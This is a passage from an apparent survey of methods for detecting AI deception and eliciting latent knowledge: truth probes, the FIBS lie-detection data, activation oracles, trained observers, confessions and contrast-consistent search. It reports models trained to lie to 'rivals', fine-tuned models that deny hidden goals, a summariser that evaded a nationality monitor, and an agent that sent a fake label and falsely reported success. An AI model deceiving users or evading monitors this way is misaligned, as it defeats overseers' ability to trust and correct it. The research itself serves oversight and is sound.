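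| uses a lot of computation | The training questions are easy enough that imitating a person is cheap. |
| relies on activations computed late, near the finished video | The thief rigs the camera first and steals only if nobody can notice, so the predictor settles what people will believe before it settles what happens. |
| would work with many different predictors | The reporter checks that it has the expected predictor and answers with nonsense otherwise. |
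| gives inconsistent answers across similar cases | The reporter learns to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. |

They considered the penalty on computation more promising than the others, especially when combined with consistency checks, because direct translation might need the least computation of any way to answer a suitable set of hard training questions.

The Alignment Research Center later received 197 proposals in a prize competition, one of which was to require that small changes in the world produce small changes in the answers. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames and the camera misses the movement. A direct translator would give much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while a human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe". The objection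 is that the predictor may not represent similar worlds with similar activations. If it stored a list of sentences, inserting "not" would change the list only slightly, but the list would then describe a very different world.

These counterexamples show only that a method can fail. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, and Christiano gave perhaps even odds that one exists. They also thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would turn out honest, because the predictor already represents the facts and translating them is a natural way to answer.

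A single direction can't simulate a person's reasoning, so a linear probe can track what people would conclude only if the model already represents that in its activations. A model trained to predict human writing plausibly does. Bao and colleagues suspect that their truth probes pick up an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, and they ask what would happen to such a probe in a system with more knowledge than people have.

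### A measured case of two labels that coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe faces the same ambiguity and a researcher can see the outcome. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example "The access flag is currently set to 1." A user then says "I am your ally" or "I am your rival" and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and each prompt sets what the letters mean, so no letter always stands for 1.

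| | Speaker is an ally | Speaker is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |

Suppose an overseer trains a truth probe on conversations with allies, where the model behaves honestly. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every conversation, so training on either set of labels produces the same θ. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

With rivals, the labels are opposites, which fixes how the probe's two AUROCs relate. For truth, a pair of trials counts as right if the one with true bit 1 gets the higher score. For the prescribed answer, the two trials swap places and the scores stay as they were. Every pair that counted as right now counts as wrong, so

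AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals in every test. At the final layer, the probe trained on allies had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 with rivals, averaged over three training runs. By the equation above, its AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. A probe trained on allies and rivals together, with truth labels for both, scored 1.000 on the same activations, though an overseer who saw only the 0.006 might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth. The activations must still have contained some trace of the true bit besides the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the joint probe couldn't have worked by combining those two. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role can express that.

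Training on allies doesn't always produce an inverted probe. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. In several models whose probes inverted at the final layer, a probe trained on allies scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. An overseer could have used that layer, but would have needed labelled conversations with rivals to find it.

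#### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

In another test, Jayabahu left the weights of Llama 3.1 8B unchanged and varied only the system prompt telling it to deceive rivals. Probes trained on allies separately for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rivals. A single probe, trained on allies under a fifteenth prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, which suggests that the prompts with low scores had not reversed the model's representation of truth.

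For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Both had correctly classified every held-out conversation with an ally, so ordinary validation, which tests a probe on more examples of the kind it was trained on, gave no reason to prefer either.

Freezing the probe doesn't always work. Jayabahu also made versions of the game in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. On these, a probe trained on the original game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

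#### What the remedy requires

The mixed probe worked because Jayabahu had set the secret bit and could label the conversations with rivals. An overseer may have no such labelled examples for a model that hasn't yet been caught lying, and the experiment doesn't show how to find a truth probe without them. In Christiano and colleagues' vault scenario, the overseer would need examples of thefts that no person can detect.

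The mixed probe also trained on about twice as many examples, so its advantage isn't entirely due to separating the labels. Jayabahu considers it a more serious limitation that the bit appears in the prompt, because a probe could be reading a leftover copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. The version with an inferred bit is evidence against simple copying in at least that case, since the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. But no model that had to infer the bit deceived rivals reliably, so the main result still comes from one game with one-letter answers. Jayabahu also didn't show that the models use the direction. Steering the lying Gemma model along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

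### How far truth probes carry over

The most favourable evidence comes from probes that Bao and colleagues trained on simple factual statements about topics such as cities, animals and inventors. They tested the probes on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probes generally beat ones trained on MMLU itself. Llama 3.1 8B answered 55% of the trivia questions correctly. Among the 80% of its answers that the probe accepted, 64% were right. The probe therefore removed a little over a third of the wrong answers and about 7% of the right ones, which is useful but far from reliable.

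*Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, though the test used one small model and only 12 facts in each subject.

Azizian and colleagues found much less transfer. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct on seven sets of questions. Probes trained on three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's questions, but those trained on biology and mathematics mostly worked only on their own material. The cosine similarity between two probes' directions was usually below 0.5. The paper's title slightly overstates this by describing the directions as orthogonal, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, not 90.

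Both experiments found transfer on general knowledge. They may disagree about other subjects partly because their labels mean different things. Bao and colleagues trained on statements that people had written and marked, while Azizian and colleagues trained on the model's own right and wrong answers. A model can represent "Paris is in Australia" as false, but if it fails to detect a mistake in its own long calculation, its activations may contain nothing that marks the answer as wrong. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. A probe trained on ready-made equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities, so a direction can carry over from arithmetic to geography when the labels describe statements given to the model.

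#### Wording and layers

A probe's output may also depend on how a statement is phrased. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of that form. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, which means they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms. Testing only affirmative statements would not have revealed the problem with layer 4.

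Probes seem to generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe could succeed while performing only slightly better than chance.

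The test itself can cause part of what looks like a failure to represent truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of each statement, not the model's activations. One trained on statements that one number is larger than another got every "smaller than" statement wrong. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the label but keeps the numbers the same, so anything that has memorised which numbers go with "true" will be wrong. The published activation probes scored 0.07 and 0.55 on this test. A score of 0.07 is to be expected from a probe that had learned mostly surface patterns.

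*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that a truth direction for medical questions still worked when the language changed between formal and informal, but not under negation or when the questions came from a different source.

#### Harder statements and unknown ones

Poulis and colleagues also made the statements harder while keeping the same facts about cities. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements that listed five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed. In arithmetic, a probe trained on statements with two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and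 colleagues could not rule out that length contributed to the low scores.

This is worrying for oversight because simple cases are the easiest for people to label. The finding concerns what a probe can read from a fixed model, which is a separate question from whether training the model itself on easy examples improves its answers to hard ones.

A model may have no belief about some statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". This is false, but a model that had never come across Bissau would have no belief about it for a probe to find. They tested 16 models on statements about invented places, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even with an added procedure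 that let them abstain. Training a probe with "neither" as a third label worked better and carried over better between subjects. The added training examples cover what a model doesn't know, and researchers can make them up without knowing the answer to any open question.

#### Different kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

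The same probes also did little better than guessing when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement. A probe trained in that setting scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. This resembles Jayabahu's inverted probe, since the prompt calls for true statements in one setting and false ones in the other.

Sycophantic lies become more distinct from other falsehoods when developers turn a base model into an assistant. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version, but 0.62 in the assistant version. A probe that generalizes to other kinds of falsehood in one version of a model may therefore fail to do so after further training.

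### Why the results differ

Ying and colleagues propose that models contain many truth directions, some that work across most domains and others that work in only one or a few. A probe trained on a single domain learns a mixture of these directions, and it works in another domain to the extent that the mixture includes directions that also work there. This would explain why a probe trained on facts about cities can work on trivia but not on sycophancy, without assuming either one universal direction or a separate one for every task.

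Ying and colleagues support this by training one probe on all their domains together, which did well on every one. Azizian and colleagues also trained on mixtures but concluded that mixing doesn't solve the problem. These results conflict less than they appear to. Ying and colleagues' mixture included labelled sycophantic lies, so the probe's success on sycophancy shows that a shared direction exists, but not that it could have been found without those labels. When Azizian and colleagues included the target task in the mixture, their probe was only slightly worse than one trained on that task alone, but performance dropped substantially when they left it out.

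Training probes on more varied data may still help in domains that nobody has labelled. Ying and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes trained on more than 40 datasets generalized robustly to new tasks. They recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that a new kind of deception could evade even a broadly trained detector.

It would help to be able to predict transfer before relying on it. Ying and colleagues found a measure that does this remarkably well. Ordinary cosine similarity treats every dimension of the activations alike, even though most of them barely vary and so can't affect a probe's ranking. Their version weights each dimension by how much it varies:

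cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the target domain, where the researcher wants to use probe A. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of domains, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. An overseer could compute Σ from unlabelled examples, but finding w_B requires training a probe in the target domain with labels that the overseer doesn't have.

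## Labels built by the experimenter or taken from the model's own behaviour

When researchers can't find out whether a claim about the world is true, they can plant a fact in a model or its prompt, as Jayabahu did with the secret bit, so that they know the answer. They can also record what the model does, such as whether it changes its answer under pressure, and use the record as a label. Neither approach needs an answer key for the target domain, but both usually depend on a claim about what the model believes, which is hard to establish.

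### Why lies are hard to label

Smith and colleagues want examples of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. To label one, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. They describe three problems.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines to be let out and then plays in the garden may be fooling its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog gives up. Smith and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a model learned to summarise loan applications through reinforcement learning. The training rewarded favouring some nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically.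 It may have planned to evade the monitor or just picked up a habit, and the summaries alone don't show which.

Another problem is role-play. One prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, but it wrote the answer as a scene from a story, beginning "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight". When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher. Gemini may have been playing a part, as an actor does, rather than lying.

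The third problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Tests like MASK compare a model's neutral answers with what it says under pressure, and assume the pressure doesn't change its belief. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, a single line telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Smith and colleagues think the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini was being honest when it said it was Qwen.

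Inferring beliefs from actions is easier for animals than for language models, because we know roughly what animals want. We know much less about what, if anything, a language model wants, and in a chat its only actions are more statements.

Smith and colleagues consider five workarounds. They think all of them are useful and none is enough:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Look for any statement the model believes is false, whatever its purpose | Researchers still have to establish the belief. |
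| Take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers | Deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest". |
| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief | Researchers have to check that the model adopted the belief, with the same tests they would use on any model. |
| Study deception that arises outside constructed tests | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there. |
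| Train on simple lies and hope the detector generalizes | This may work, but testing it takes examples of strategic deception. |

To use the fine-tuning workaround, researchers can write documents about a fictional world in which some fact holds and train the model on them. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which this sometimes failed to implant the belief, especially when the belief was implausible.

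### Knowing falsehoods

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took the first of these workarounds and dropped intent from the definition. A model's reply contains a "knowing falsehood" if it asserts at least one statement that the model believes is false in that context. A misleading but true statement doesn't count if the model believes it, but a true statement does count if the model believes it is false. For example, a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia tells a knowing falsehood if it says the capital is Canberra.

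They accept any one of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

1. **Evidence in context.** The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the result of a tool the model used.
2. **Neutral elicitation.** The model reliably makes the statement when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and contradicts it only under pressure.
3. **Training.** The model has learned its training data well, and it could not have done so without taking the statement to be true.

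Labels based on evidence in context take by far the least work, because the transcript settles the label and researchers can reuse the example with any competent model without testing that model's beliefs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind for AI agents and makes no claim about intent. It compares an agent's report to the user with the record of what the agent had seen and done by then. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own text file under the original filename, sent that, and reported that it had sent the printable label, which the record alone shows to be false.

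Hollinsworth and colleagues built a training set, FIBS, almost entirely from cases that can be settled from the transcript or common knowledge. They usually took a conversation in which they already knew whether the assistant had answered honestly, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, so a probe can't predict the label from the reply alone.

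FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts, selected from 455,899 by filtering out doubtful labels and balancing the rest. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, checked a sample and disagreed with about 0.74% of the labels. Some of the conversations come from medical exam questions and TruthfulQA, so FIBS still needs answer keys, but only for questions somebody has already answered.

### The same denial from different models

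The harder test is whether a probe trained on such cases can catch a lie that the transcript doesn't reveal. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, had reported discouraging results on 13 models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of these models, for example, assumes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender.

To check that the fine-tuned models had such beliefs, they discarded any denial in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some of the models indirectly, for instance by asking the gender models to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, the models based on Qwen 3.5 27B showed the intended assumption 60% of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.6 27B showed it 78% of the time.

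Three detectors that read activations or output probabilities did well on lies that the model was prompted to tell, with median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest statements) between 0.81 and 0.85. On the fine-tuned models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for lies that showed up there. They also point out that any such test is circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that somebody can detect in at least one setting.

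Hollinsworth and colleagues took seven of these models, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, and trained an eighth that steers users towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about the other models' goals. A denial is a lie if the goal is the model's own and honest if it belongs to another model, even if the words are the same. They kept only lies in which the chain of thought revealed the goal, and removed that reasoning before the probe read the activations.

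Their main probe is a small neural network that reads six of the model's layers over the last exchange. They asked "Did you respond truthfully?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's reply, and used the difference between the probe's two scores. When two models both denied having a goal that only one of them had, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

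The results for each model's own goal were more mixed. The "self-report" column below shows a probe-free baseline, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" after the same question.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies the probe catches at 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
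| Praises Anthropic researchers' work uncritically | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe and the self-report baseline have the same median AUROC, 0.91, so on these models an overseer could do about as well by asking the model and reading the probabilities as by training a probe. The results in the last column are much less impressive than the AUROCs, because with few false alarms the probe misses more than half of the lies in six of the eight models.

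The Bird Labs model provides the best evidence that the probe responds to something other than the wording of a denial. The model promotes the company only when one line of its system prompt marks the user as an enterprise customer. When that line marked the user as a free customer, the probe flagged 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense believes it has no hidden goal when talking to free customers. If so, an auditor who tested it only as a free customer would probably miss the hidden goal, even with an excellent probe.

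#### How far this answers the earlier result

On the seven shared behaviours, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the best earlier probe. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because their probe had access to the chain of thought in this test and the earlier figure also covers models based on Qwen 3.5. Their own simple linear probes, each using one layer, had medians of 0.74 to 0.86 across the four layers tested. A poor choice of layer could therefore explain much of the earlier failure, and choosing the best layer requires labelled lies.

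The model that gets maths wrong raises a more basic difficulty, because the probe's low AUROC of 0.63 doesn't show whether the probe missed real lies or some of the labels were wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone merely asks about it. When they put an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation may be right, but they had already selected lies in which the chain of thought revealed the goal, and they treated this as evidence of belief for the other models.

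#### Comparing the model with itself

A test based on neutral elicitation has less of this problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and kept those that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a note saying that the answer key marked a different option as correct. Sometimes the model argued for that option without mentioning the note. In those cases, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and filled in "Yes" as its reply. This was false, because the model had consistently chosen another option before they added the note.

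The probe and the self-report baseline were both nearly perfect on all but the smallest models. This label comes from comparing what the model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. It doesn't depend on which option is right, so an overseer could collect such labels on questions that nobody can answer.

Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China often make false statements. On every model except the smallest, all the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98. These labels do depend on access to the truth, because they came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship. The test also left out the 81% to 92% of answers that Haiku didn't rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. The truthful answers came from between 2 and 22 questions per model, so recognising the topic could have raised a probe's score.

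Much of this evidence is artificial. Two versions of one Google model wrote 47% of the replies in FIBS, usually under instructions that the transcript leaves out. The hidden goals came from training each model to imitate a version of itself that had been given a secret instruction. A goal that a model acquired by accident in ordinary training might look different in its activations.

### Semantic entropy

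A label can also record how much a model's answers vary. Semantic entropy measures whether a model gives answers with different meanings when asked the same question several times. A researcher samples, say, ten answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's in Paris" go together. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight mean Paris and two mean Rome, it is 0.50, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is making something up. Another language model usually groups the answers, and this requires knowing whether two answers mean the same thing but not whether either is true.

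Sampling ten answers per question takes a lot of compute, so researchers can train a probe to predict the entropy instead. They compute the entropy for a set of questions, label each question as high or low, and fit a logistic probe to the model's activations, as they would to predict truth. The probe can then estimate the model's uncertainty from a single run. Labelling the questions and training the probe don't require an answer key, but choosing the entropy above which to distrust an answer does.

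If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers have an entropy of 0, and the probe learns to treat that mistake as safe. This is a worse problem for misconceptions common in the training data than for obscure facts, where a guessing model would probably give a different answer each time.

### Models trained to describe a model

Each probe answers one fixed question. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Researchers insert the activations at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt and add a question.

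Researchers train an oracle on questions with known answers, which can be simple facts about the input. For example, they can give it a model's activations on a sentence and train it to reproduce the sentence, which they already have. They hope the oracle will then answer questions for which nobody has labels. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested this with a model trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle had to name the word, although its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

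Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried an oracle on their hidden-goal denials. Its median AUROC was 0.94, slightly above their probe's, and it did much better than the probe on the two gender models. The oracle had more information, since it read all 64 layers over the whole input. They also gave it a choice of two answers, so they could directly compare the probabilities it assigned to each.

Free-text answers are harder to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* warns that an oracle can fail to put into words a concept that the activations contain, and that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's report of no hidden goal is therefore only weak evidence that there isn't one.

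#### Predicting behaviour

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes its labels from what a model later does. The researchers gave Qwen 3.6 27B an extra role, the "observer", which answers questions about the assistant. The two share weights, so the observer has access to the computation behind the assistant's replies.

They trained the observer in two stages. In one first-stage exercise, they sampled five replies from the assistant to each prompt and had another model write questions and answers about them. The observer saw only the prompt and had to predict the answers. In another, they told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to describe its behaviour without seeing the instruction.

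The second stage used reinforcement learning. The observer estimated, for example, how likely a behaviour would be if someone edited the prompt. Its penalty was (p − q)², where p was its estimate and q was the frequency of the behaviour in the samples. An estimate of 0.7 for a behaviour that occurred nine times out of ten gave a penalty of 0.04. Grading this requires recognising the behaviour in a reply, which is much easier than judging whether a difficult answer is right.

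The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907 on five tests it had not trained on, including sycophancy and lying under pressure. Asking the untrained assistant directly gave 0.776, an external model that read the transcript scored 0.828, and an activation oracle scored 0.796. The observer did best when it answered immediately. When it reasoned before stating a probability, it scored 0.823, about the same as an external model that did the same.

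Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps. Shared weights may not explain the whole gap, because both models also scored below the external model, which had no such training. The researchers acknowledge that the observer may be predicting the assistant's behaviour without reading its internal states. They didn't test the observer on models fine-tuned to have hidden goals, where this distinction would matter most.

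Training the observer also made the assistant more forthcoming when asked directly, raising the AUROC of direct questioning from 0.776 to 0.892. The researchers couldn't determine why. They advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade them.

### Confessions

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to report their own misconduct. After answering, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut.

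Scoring a confession requires the grader to know more than the other methods do. A grader can score a prediction about behaviour by sampling the behaviour, but to score a confession it must know whether the model did something wrong and whether the confession left anything out. That is feasible if a model claims to have run a program and the record shows that it didn't. But if a model hides a subtle flaw in a research plan, a grader who can't find the flaw may reward a confession that doesn't mention it. Training on cases that a grader can check might teach a general habit of owning up, but this too relies on the hope that what a model learns from easy cases will generalize to hard ones.

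*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* points out that confessions are also limited by what the model knows about itself. The other labels based on belief or behaviour have the same limit. Suppose a new drug is dangerous, but the model sincerely believes it is safe and says "safe" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy of its answers is 0. Neutral elicitation correctly records that the model believes the drug is safe, so a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods flags nothing. An observer correctly predicts that the model will say "safe" again, and a model confessing honestly has nothing to admit. Every method has worked as intended, but the overseer still doesn't know that the drug is dangerous.

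## Finding a truth direction without labels

The truth probes described so far need statements labeled true or false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to replace those labels with logical consistency. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be right answers to a clear-cut question.

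### The method step by step

1. Turn each question into a contrast pair, the same question completed with two opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and save the activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train a probe p(x) = σ(θ · h + b), where h is the activation after the subtraction. Its output is p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.
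5. Answer each question by averaging the two estimates that "Yes" is right: ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻).

The subtraction is there to remove the difference between the words "Yes" and "No". Suppose an activation has only two numbers, one that depends on the last word and one that depends on truth:

| Text | Activation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |
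| Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes | (5, 0) | (0, −2) |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? No | (1, 4) | (0, 2) |

The "Yes" average is (5, 2) and the "No" average is (1, 2). Before the subtraction, a probe could use the first number to score every "Yes" high and every "No" low. Its two scores would always be opposite but would have nothing to do with the question. After the subtraction, the probe can use only the second number.

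The training loss for each pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve this, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises the probe unless at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
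| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

With θ = (0, 1) and b = 0, the probe assigns the two cat texts probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The total loss is about 0.014, and the probe's answer is "Yes" with a probability of 0.88.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five early language models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. CCS also worked in one case where the model's output was of little use. They gave DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in missing words, product reviews with no words missing. CCS classified 93.7% of the reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for the best method they had of using the model's output.

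In another test, they put nonsense such as "How many squigs are in a bonk? 3" before each question. The accuracy of a model called UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when they asked it directly, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the odd text may just have confused the model. The result therefore may not show that a probe can recover the truth from a model that is saying something false.

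#### Using the largest difference

A simpler variant drops the loss. After the subtraction, it takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. Questions whose differences fall on opposite sides of zero along this direction get opposite answers. In the example with cats and sums, the differences are (0, 4) and (0, −4), so the direction is again the second number.

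This variant averaged 70.1%, almost as much as CCS, although it never checks whether probabilities add up to 1. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) found a likely reason by training CCS probes on Llama 2 7B with one of the two loss terms removed. On film reviews, accuracy was 87% with both terms, 81% with only the confidence loss and 60% with only the consistency loss. The confidence loss favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, so in practice CCS comes close to finding a principal component. Most of CCS's success seems to come from the contrast pairs, in which truth is often the largest remaining difference.

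### Choosing the sign and the layer

Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues calculated the probe's accuracy on the test questions under both interpretations and reported the higher figure, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would have counted as 70% accurate.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) chose the sign by AUROC on separate validation questions, which is a fairer test but still uses labels. They cite an earlier finding that some probes with random weights reach a high AUROC with no training except this choice of sign.

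The principal-component variant has the same ambiguity. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows that this is because swapping the two statements in a pair reverses their difference but does not change the direction of greatest variation. The paper also points out that labels can enter earlier, when somebody writes the pairs. To pair a true statement about a city with a false one, the writer has to know which is true. Adding "Yes" and "No" to a question avoids this, as long as the question has a definite answer.

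Burns and colleagues describe a way, in principle, to tell without labels which side of a probe means "true". Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "22 + 59 = 237" on the other. One of them must be false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. This works only if the model represents the truth of combined statements. The method would work equally well on a probe that had found somebody's opinions, but it would then show which side that person considers false.

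Burns and colleagues mostly used the last layer, a choice that requires no labels, but found that middle layers worked better in two of their models. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer whose AUROC exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer scores 0.90, for example, the rule picks the first layer to reach 0.88. The rule is a sensible way to avoid late layers that mostly reflect what the model is about to output, but applying it requires labels.

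### Other features with zero loss

Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no feature of the questions. Let h(q) be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by

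p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is (h(q) − (1 − (1 − h(q))))² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h(q), 1 − h(q))², which is also 0 because one of the two numbers is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h(q).

Suppose four film reviews each come with the opinion of a reader called Alice, and each contrast pair ends in "positive" or "negative":

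| Review is | Alice thinks it is | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Opinion probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
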